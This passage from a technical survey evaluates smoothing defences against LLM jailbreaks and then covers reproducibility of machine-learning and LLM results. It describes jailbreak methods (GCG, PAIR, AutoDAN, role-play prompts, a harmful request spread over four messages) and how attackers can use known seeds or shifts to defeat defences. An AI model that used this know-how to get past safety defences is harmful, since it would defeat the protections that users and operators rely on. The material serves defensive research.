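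A small network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 GCG attacks, 50 PAIR attacks and 50 harmless instructions, rewarding it when the language model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. It learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks and, for harmless prompts, spelling and tense changes, which alter the text little.

When Ji and colleagues aimed the attacks directly at the defended model, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 34%, compared with 76% without a defence, and AutoDAN's was 42%, compared with 90%. With the best version of SmoothLLM, the rates were 48% and 56%. A system that always summarised the prompt had rates of 38% and 46%, so much of the benefit came from that one rewrite. Choosing among the seven rewrites at random worked worse than SmoothLLM, with rates of 58% and 68%. Each figure comes from 50 harmful requests,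 so a single request changes it by two percentage points.

Semantic smoothing also preserved most of the model's usefulness. With it, Vicuna met 44.2% of the requirements in the instruction test, compared with 46.8% without a defence. Ji and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on the model it protects, which has to rewrite prompts as well as refuse harmful ones.

Self-denoised smoothing hides random words in the prompt, has the same model fill the gaps, and votes over the results. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) reports that this kind of defence can stop 50% to 60% of PAIR attacks aimed at the defended model.

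### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The system first damages each copy of the prompt by changing random characters or words, then repairs it with one of Ji and colleagues' seven rewrites. The damage should break the attack, and the repair should give the model normal text like its training data. If the model answers most of the repaired copies, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

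Lin and colleagues took the idea of repairing altered prompts from denoised smoothing for images, where a second network removes the defender's noise before classification. They argue that the repair does not simply restore the attack, because it rephrases the whole prompt, while the damage affects only a few words. Removing the repair step raised the GCG attack's success rate from 0% to 7.2% on Vicuna and from 1.0% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5.

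The table gives success rates for PAIR, which Lin and colleagues ran against the defended system whenever a defence was in place. The last column shows how well Vicuna followed ordinary instructions. Erase-and-Check, included for comparison, does not use voting. It deletes parts of the prompt and blocks the whole prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed |
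|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, trained selector | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained selector | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 19.3% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing did better than semantic smoothing on every model, but only by two to six percentage points. Erase-and-Check protected every model at least as well, though it halved Vicuna's score for following instructions. A newer version of AutoDAN, which Lin and colleagues did not aim at the defended system, still succeeded 38% of the time against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5.

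Lin and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack, PAIR, arguing that gradient-based attacks cannot work on a defence that has no gradients. But an attacker can compute gradients on a smooth substitute for the defence, as Robey and colleagues did for SmoothLLM.

The running time rose from 0.7 seconds for one copy to 1.6 seconds for two and 7.7 seconds for ten. With two copies, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 stayed at or below 1%.

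### What the guarantee covers

The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy. The vote over N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For ten copies and ε = 5%, α must be at least 89%. More copies lower this minimum towards 50%, but never below it.

This bound is stricter than necessary, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. They derived it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on the probability that an average of independent trials will be far from its expected value. The exact binomial formula shows that a refusal rate of 70% per copy is enough. The table gives exact values, with ties counted as refusals.

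| Chance that the model refuses one copy | Vote over 10 copies refuses | Vote over 100 copies refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 30% | 15% | about 0% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Voting amplifies a model's existing tendency to refuse or comply. If the model refuses 70% of altered copies, a vote over ten copies raises the chance of refusal to 95%, but if it refuses only 30%, the vote lowers the chance to 15%. Voting over ten copies helps only when the model refuses more than about 42% of them, and adding copies makes both the benefit and the harm larger.

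The theorem is correct, but it does not establish how often the model refuses altered copies of a given jailbreak, which is the difficult part. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises by at least a fixed amount with each extra percentage of the prompt that the system alters, but a jailbreak need not behave that way. The smoothing theorem for images, by contrast, covers every change within a stated distance. The guarantee for prompts no longer applies if the attacker finds one that the model keeps answering after random alterations.

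Under the voting rule, an attack succeeds only if the model answers at least six of ten copies. If the model had refused 89% of the copies of every jailbreak, fewer than 5% of attacks would have succeeded. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, the newer AutoDAN succeeded 38% of the time on two models, so the theorem's condition must have failed for a large share of its prompts.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

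*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language. The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including discussion forums, code repositories and academic papers, and added some of their own. The harmful intent in such a prompt lies in its overall meaning, for example in a role-play scenario, so random changes have no fragile string to break, and a rewrite that preserves the meaning should leave the attack intact.

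The experiments used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, run on a local workstation. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters replaced, while semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing each used seven copies. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
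| Granite 4.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 28.0 |
| Phi-4 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 |

The means are a poor measure of the defences. Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so no defence could improve them, and nearly all the change in the means comes from Granite and Phi-4.

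Pratap and colleagues emphasise Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, which they call the largest effect in their single-prompt tests. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is twice as large and statistically much clearer. That defence made Granite considerably safer but may have made Phi-4 less safe. The success rates leave out 43 of the 600 self-denoised runs, which ended in software errors.

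The vote itself could account for only part of the rise in Phi-4's attack success rate. A vote over ten copies can multiply that rate by at most about 1.23, which would take 24% to just under 30%. For the true rate to reach 38%, Phi-4 would have to answer the altered prompts more often than the originals. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typing errors make a prompt look less like the ones the model learned to refuse. They predict that more errors would make a model like Phi-4 even less safe, but they did not test this.

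The rise may also be partly due to chance. A difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect, and Pratap and colleagues compared 30 pairs of models and defences without adjusting for the number of comparisons. All of Phi-4's results are measured against a single run without a defence, so if that run happened to give a low figure, every defence would look worse than it is.

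The audit's figures can also vary considerably for reasons unrelated to a defence. Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which looks for text that a reference model finds improbable. Such a filter can block a prompt but cannot make the model more willing to answer it. Yet with the filter in place, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma and fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4, even though the perplexity detector flagged no prompts. A second rule in the filter may explain part of the fall on Phi-4, but the 13-point change is almost as large as the rise under SmoothLLM.

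The audit has other limits. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers counted as jailbreaks, and three people checked only a subset of its decisions. Pratap and colleagues did not measure how often the voting defences refused harmless prompts. They do not mention the trained selector in their settings for semantic smoothing, and the method was much weaker without it in Ji and colleagues' tests too. Pratap and colleagues also did not test Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, which relies on the same rewrites for its repair step.

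The attacks were also not tuned to any defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The risk of a jailbreak also increases with the number of attempts, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats as a general law.

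For the fluent prompts in the audit, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Gemma, OLMo and Qwen refused every prompt with or without a vote, while no defence brought the attack success rate against Granite below 28%. But a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts when it had no defence. Pratap and colleagues then spread the harmful request over four messages, with a program monitoring the conversation instead of a vote, and the attack succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 in 75.7% of conversations and against OLMo in 5.0%.

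## Whether predictions and robustness results can be repeated

A machine-learning result can change even when the method stays the same. The developer may have retrained the model with a new seed, the server may have run the same model slightly differently, or the test may have been too small.

### Ensembles that agree after retraining

Two classifiers that differ only in their training seed usually have about the same accuracy but label some inputs differently. In lending or medicine, a person's result can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of seed. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured this effect by training hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. On German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, at least two networks in a group of 24 disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. On the other six datasets, networks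 disagreed on 3.7% to 9.8% of the test cases.

Their remedy, a selective ensemble, votes over models trained with different seeds and abstains when the vote is close.

1. Train n models by the same recipe, each with its own seed.
2. Give the input to every model and count the votes for the two leading classes, n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction.
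4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

This is the test Cohen and colleagues used to predict a label, applied to the votes of separately trained models instead of noisy copies. Black and colleagues set α to 0.05. An ensemble of five models then always abstains, because five fair coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. If all the votes go to two classes, the leading class needs 9 votes out of 10, 12 out of 15 or 15 out of 20 for the ensemble to predict it.

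Suppose a developer could train a model with every possible seed and record the most common label for each input. The test ensures that, on any given input, an ensemble returns a different label from this one with probability at most α. Two ensembles with separate seeds can therefore give different outputs only if at least one of them abstains or returns a label other than the most common one. If β is an upper bound on the average abstention rate, adding up the chances for both ensembles gives

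P(outputs differ) ≤ 2(α + β).

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the bound is 14%. Disagreements here include cases where one ensemble returns a label and the other abstains. If only conflicting labels count, the bound is 2α, or 10%.

The measured results were much better than either figure. With ten or more models per ensemble, Black and colleagues found no disagreement on any test case in any of the seven datasets. They must have counted only conflicting labels, because each ensemble of ten abstained on 29% of applicants in German Credit, and different ensembles are unlikely to have abstained on the same people. Conflicts are rare because they require at least nine models in one ensemble to predict "good risk" and at least nine in the other to predict "bad risk". Even for an applicant whom each model is equally likely to label either way, that happens in about one pair of ensembles in 4,300.

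The table gives the results for models that differ in their seeds. In the fourth column, an abstention counts as an error.

| Dataset | Single models disagree | Ensemble of 20 abstains | Ensemble of 20 right | Ordinary vote of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 16.5% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 2.4% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 6.0% | 1.4% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
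| Warfarin (drug dose) | 9.8% | 3.1% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 2.3% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 6.1% | 3.6% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Colon (tissue images) | 3.7% | 1.9% | 92.1% | 93.8% |

On German Credit, an ordinary vote would have been right about half of the time on the applicants the ensemble declined to judge, so abstaining mostly removed predictions that were little better than guesses. On Warfarin, the ensembles recommended a dose for 97% of patients and never contradicted one another, but about 31% of those recommendations were wrong. If nearly every model trained the same way makes the same mistake, the ensembles will make it too.

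The bound also gives no protection against an attacker. It holds for altered inputs, but the most common label for an altered input may be the one the attacker wants. If an altered picture makes most of the models give the same wrong label, the vote for that label will be decisive, and a second ensemble trained the same way will probably return it too.

Two models can also give the same label while relying on different features. Black and colleagues used gradients to rank the features behind each prediction on the German Credit dataset, and found that two networks shared fewer than two of their top five features on average. Averaging the gradients over an ensemble made the rankings more consistent, which matters if a lender has to explain a refusal.

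### Agreement through shared random numbers

Voting makes the effect of random choices smaller. Replicable learning instead uses random choices to create agreement. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Reproducibility in Learning*, and later changed its name from reproducibility to replicability to match the terms of the Association for Computing Machinery. A learning algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

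P( A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are separate samples of data from the same source and r is a string of random numbers that both runs share. Two teams with different data but the same r must get exactly the same output, except with probability ρ.

Suppose two teams estimate what share of emails is spam and get 0.437 and 0.447. Rounding both estimates to a fixed grid could make them match, but the rounded answers will often differ if the true share lies close to a boundary between two cells. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore shift the grid at random.

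1. Choose the width of the cells, here 0.1.
2. Draw a shift between 0 and 0.1 at random and give it to both teams. Each boundary moves up by that amount.
3. Each team finds the cell that contains its estimate and reports the midpoint.

With a shift of 0.02, both estimates lie between 0.42 and 0.52, so both teams report 0.47. With a shift of 0.04, the estimates fall on either side of the boundary at 0.44, so the teams report 0.39 and 0.49. Since the estimates are 0.01 apart and the boundaries are 0.1 apart, the probability that the teams report different values is 0.01/0.1, or 10%. This holds whatever the true share is, because the shift does not depend on it.

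Agreement takes a lot of data. To ensure that their estimates are within 0.01 of each other, both teams need estimates within 0.005 of the truth. By the standard formula, each team needs about 106,000 emails to do this with 99% confidence. Rounding then adds an error of up to 0.05, so the total error is at most 0.055. A team that wanted only that accuracy, without needing to agree with another team, would need about 880 emails. In general, halving the chance of disagreement takes four times as much data, and Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no method can do much better on this problem.

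Similar rounding can make other algorithms replicable, including one that learns a linear boundary between two classes. The bound on the data this algorithm needs grows slightly faster than the eighth power of 1/τ, where τ is the gap between the classes, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by about 350. These methods are a long way from practical use in training deep networks.

Some tasks require the shared random numbers. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) uses them to model sharing a seed, and describes earlier work that found tasks no algorithm can learn replicably without them. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) shows that estimating an average does not require them under a looser definition of agreement. Learning a classifier from data that no available rule fits perfectly still requires them under that definition.

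The definition assumes that both samples come honestly from the same source. An attacker who can poison the data gains a lot by learning the shift. If the first team's estimate is 0.437 and the attacker knows that a boundary lies at 0.44, raising the estimate by just over 0.003 changes the reported share from 0.39 to 0.49. That requires altering about 320 of the 106,000 emails. An attacker who does not know the shift would succeed only 3% of the time with the same change. To be certain of success, they would have to move the estimate by 0.1, which requires altering about 10,600 emails.

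The shift cannot stay secret forever, because another team needs it to replicate the result. The developer can draw it after the data is final and then publish it, since the attacker can no longer use it by that point. The problem returns when the model is retrained on new data. If the developer keeps the old shift to preserve agreement with the earlier result, the attacker already knows it. Drawing a new shift removes that advantage, but the result may then differ from the earlier one even if nothing in the world has changed.

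### Why a language model's answer changes at temperature zero

Sharing a seed is enough to repeat a result only if the computer does the same calculations each time, and for large language models it often does not. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but answers from commercial services still vary.

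The variation starts with rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. If the computer first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total is 1.01. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the total, and computing each token requires many long sums.

Servers run several users' requests together in a batch to save time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the processor splits each sum into parts. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the rounding in one user's answer.

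Horace He and others at Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that results vary mainly because the batch changes with the server's load. Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, but most kernels, the individual programs that run on the processor, return the same result for the same batch. Willison (2025) quotes the post as saying that the problem also occurs on other kinds of processor.

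A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a sentence continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can also differ.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them in changing batches and compared the 512-token answers. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first differing token, most pairs of answers diverged almost immediately.

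Long answers are more likely to change between runs because they contain more near ties. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, a 512-token answer would stay the same about 60% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found the problem especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning, where it can also affect accuracy. Changing the batch size or the number or type of processors changed the answers.

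Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, according to a summary by zhu-weijie (2025). After the company switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Defences such as SmoothLLM alter copies of a prompt at random and take a vote over the model's answers. An owner who logs the random seed can recreate the altered prompts exactly, but the model may answer some of them differently when they are rerun. If the original vote was close, those differences can reverse the decision.

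### The price of repeatable answers

The kernels Thinking Machines used are called batch-invariant. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, have adopted kernels of this kind. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, one task took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without them.

Gond and colleagues measured larger losses. On their hardware, the batch-invariant version of one matrix multiplication reached at most 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard version. A server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports that a single matrix multiplication can take up to 36.2 times as long.

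Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks the results afterwards.

1. Generate tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. Run the model again over a block of recent tokens, typically 32 to 64. The blocks always have the same size, so the processor always adds in the same order.
3. If the two runs agree, send the tokens to the user. If they differ, go back to the last token that matched and continue from there.

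The check is fast because the model can process a whole block of existing tokens at once, but has to write new ones one at a time. For more than half of the requests, the model never had to go back and rewrite any tokens. Requests that do not need repeatable answers skip the check.

*MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by running it only at steps where the leading tokens have similar scores, which makes a flip likely. It made Llama-3.1-8B's answers repeatable while checking 18.56% of steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had more near ties and needed checks on 49.50%. The score margin that triggers a check must be wide enough, since a flip outside it would go unnoticed. *CoRun* instead pads the batches so that ordinary kernels can give consistent results without being fully batch-invariant.

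Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights in the usual 16-bit format but do all the calculations in 32-bit. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, so they reverse fewer near ties, but the order in which numbers are added can still vary.

Testers sometimes want a model's answers to vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference altogether, and Gond and colleagues accept that variety is useful in creative work. In a jailbreak test, a single answer at temperature zero shows only one of the answers a user might get at a higher temperature, and an attacker can keep asking until a harmful one appears. A tester can get both variety and repeatability by sampling many answers, each with a logged seed, on a system that removes the effect of batching.

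### Certified robustness that depends on the seed

Robustness figures can vary far more with the training seed than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds. For each network and each of 100 test digits, they tried to prove that no change within an L-infinity limit could alter the network's answer. They used α,β-CROWN rather than randomised smoothing. This program tracks the possible values through a network layer by layer. They did the same for ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars.

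| Pictures | Budget | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified robustness differed by up to 83 points.

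Part of the contrast comes from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so their accuracies were bound to be similar. With some seeds, the networks probably reached that level sooner and so trained for less time.

The spread also depends on the budget. The networks were not trained for robustness, and the average share certified fell by about 59 points as the budget rose from 0.006 to 0.008. At that rate, a network that can withstand changes only 0.001 larger than another can will have a certified share about 30 points higher. The standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to fairly modest differences in the size of change each network can withstand. The spread would be much smaller at a budget where nearly every network passes or nearly every network fails.

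Ten networks are also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the mean at a budget of 0.007 runs from about 34% to 75%. The standard deviation is uncertain too, but it is far too large to be explained by which 100 digits were used, since they were the same for every network.

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains that 11 papers on certified robustness reported without confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison is not a fair test of those papers. They proposed methods for making networks or their certificates more robust, and a spread measured on ordinarily trained networks at a steep point on the curve may not apply to those methods. The argument from the Mars pictures is even weaker, because the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points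 at five of the six budgets and above 8.5 only at the highest.

They also tested whether the seeds that gave more robust networks on one half of the 100 pictures did so on the other half. On MNIST, the correlation between a network's results on the two halves was at least 96.6%, so some networks really were more robust than others. On the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 31.1%. With only 50 pictures in each half, chance may have changed the results by about as much as the networks differed.

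Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the most robust one. The practice seems reasonable for a developer who wants one good model, provided that they measure the chosen model again on new pictures. But the developer should not treat that model's score as typical of the training method, because another developer who follows the method will usually get a lower score.

### What a repeatable robustness report needs

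Other teams need materials from the original study to repeat its results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared both code and data, but five of the 15 that shared data alone. Missing random seeds did not appear to predict failure, perhaps because the team accepted different numbers if they supported the same conclusion.

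A reported result can be compared with others only if the report includes everything that could change it. The table lists what to include for the defences and attacks in the preceding sections.

| What can move the figure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training seed | The number of models, each model's result, their mean and standard deviation |
| Choice of test inputs | How many there were, how the researchers chose them, and a confidence interval |
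| Noise in the defence | Draws per prediction, attempts per input, and whether the average, a majority or the worst attempt counts |
| Attack | Steps, restarts, draws per step, and the altered inputs themselves |
| Certificate | Noise level, number of noisy copies, permitted error and any time limit |
| Computer | Type and number of processors, numerical precision, batch size and software versions |

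Testing more pictures does not make up for training only one model. Suppose robust accuracy averages about 50% and varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of five points. Testing one model on 10,000 pictures estimates the method's average with a standard error of about 5.0 points, nearly all of it from the seed. Testing ten models on one shared set of 1,000 pictures takes the same number of predictions and reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points, but it requires nine more training runs.

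Comparing two methods takes even more models. With the same spread between seeds, a researcher would need about 17 per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of five points. In *Learning to be Reproducible*, Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026) cite earlier recommendations of at least 25 runs and note that this is often impractical. They propose instead a training loss that penalises sudden changes between rounds of training and uneven scores within a class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the standard deviation of one network's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.08 points. Those results concern ordinary accuracy, and steadying it may do little for robustness, since Le and Cao's networks differed in robustness despite having almost identical accuracy.

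An owner who reports on one finished model does not need several training seeds, because the claim concerns only that model, but they still need enough test inputs. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points with 100 test images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000.

Using fewer noise draws makes a result less certain and can also shift it in one direction. Take a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 whose base classifier gives one label to 99% of noisy copies. The certified radius will usually be about 1.15 with 100,000 copies but about 0.99 with 1,000, because the lower bound on the label's share of the votes must allow for more sampling error. Two teams could therefore test the same model correctly and publish different certified accuracies only because they used different numbers of copies.

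Hardware can affect certification even when it involves no random draws. Le and Cao cite a 2025 competition for verification programs in which the same check gave different results on different machines because of rounding. They also limited each proof to five minutes, so a slower computer might have certified fewer digits.

### Recording seeds without helping attackers

Ahmed and colleagues repeat earlier advice to set seeds consistently and to log the state of the random number generator. Researchers can publish their seeds once an experiment is over, but a log that lets the owner of a working system replay a prediction could also let an attacker predict the next one. For a random defence, the log's safety depends on whether old entries reveal anything about future draws.

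If a system uses one ordinary random-number generator for all its predictions, anyone who reads the generator's state in the log can compute every later random number from it. A safer system draws a new, long seed from the operating system's secure source for each prediction, after the input has arrived. Attackers then cannot know the seed while preparing the input, and knowing an old seed doesn't help them predict the next one.

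The seed must also be hard to guess. Many developers set theirs to 42, as Gond and colleagues remark, so an attacker would try that number first.

A system's owner can avoid storing a separate seed for every prediction by keeping one secret key and computing each seed from the key and the request number with a keyed hash function. The owner can then recreate any past seed and give it to an auditor without revealing the key. However, a stolen key exposes every seed computed from it, including future ones, so the owner should replace it regularly.

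An auditor may also want proof that the owner did not try several seeds and report only the best result. The owner can publish a hash of the seed before the test and reveal the seed afterwards, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash. The seed has to be long and random, because an attacker could find a short one by hashing every possibility. This check cannot detect a tampered generator, because it would produce the same biased noise again from the same seed.

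If a defence reuses one fixed seed, an old log entry also reveals the noise the defence will add later, so the log has to stay secret while the seed is in use.

A seed alone may not be enough to replay a decision. The log should also record the input, the versions of the model and software, and the type of processor. For a language model, it should include the batch size, unless the model runs with a method that stops batch size from affecting the output. If the log also includes the individual votes, an investigator can see whether a different answer on replay came from one borderline vote or from a larger fault.

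Training seeds are less sensitive. Someone who has the seed, the data and the code might be able to train an almost exact copy of the model and attack it in private. But without the seed they could still train a similar model, and adversarial examples often transfer between models that differ only in their seeds. Keeping the seed secret therefore adds little protection, and publishing it helps other researchers check the result.
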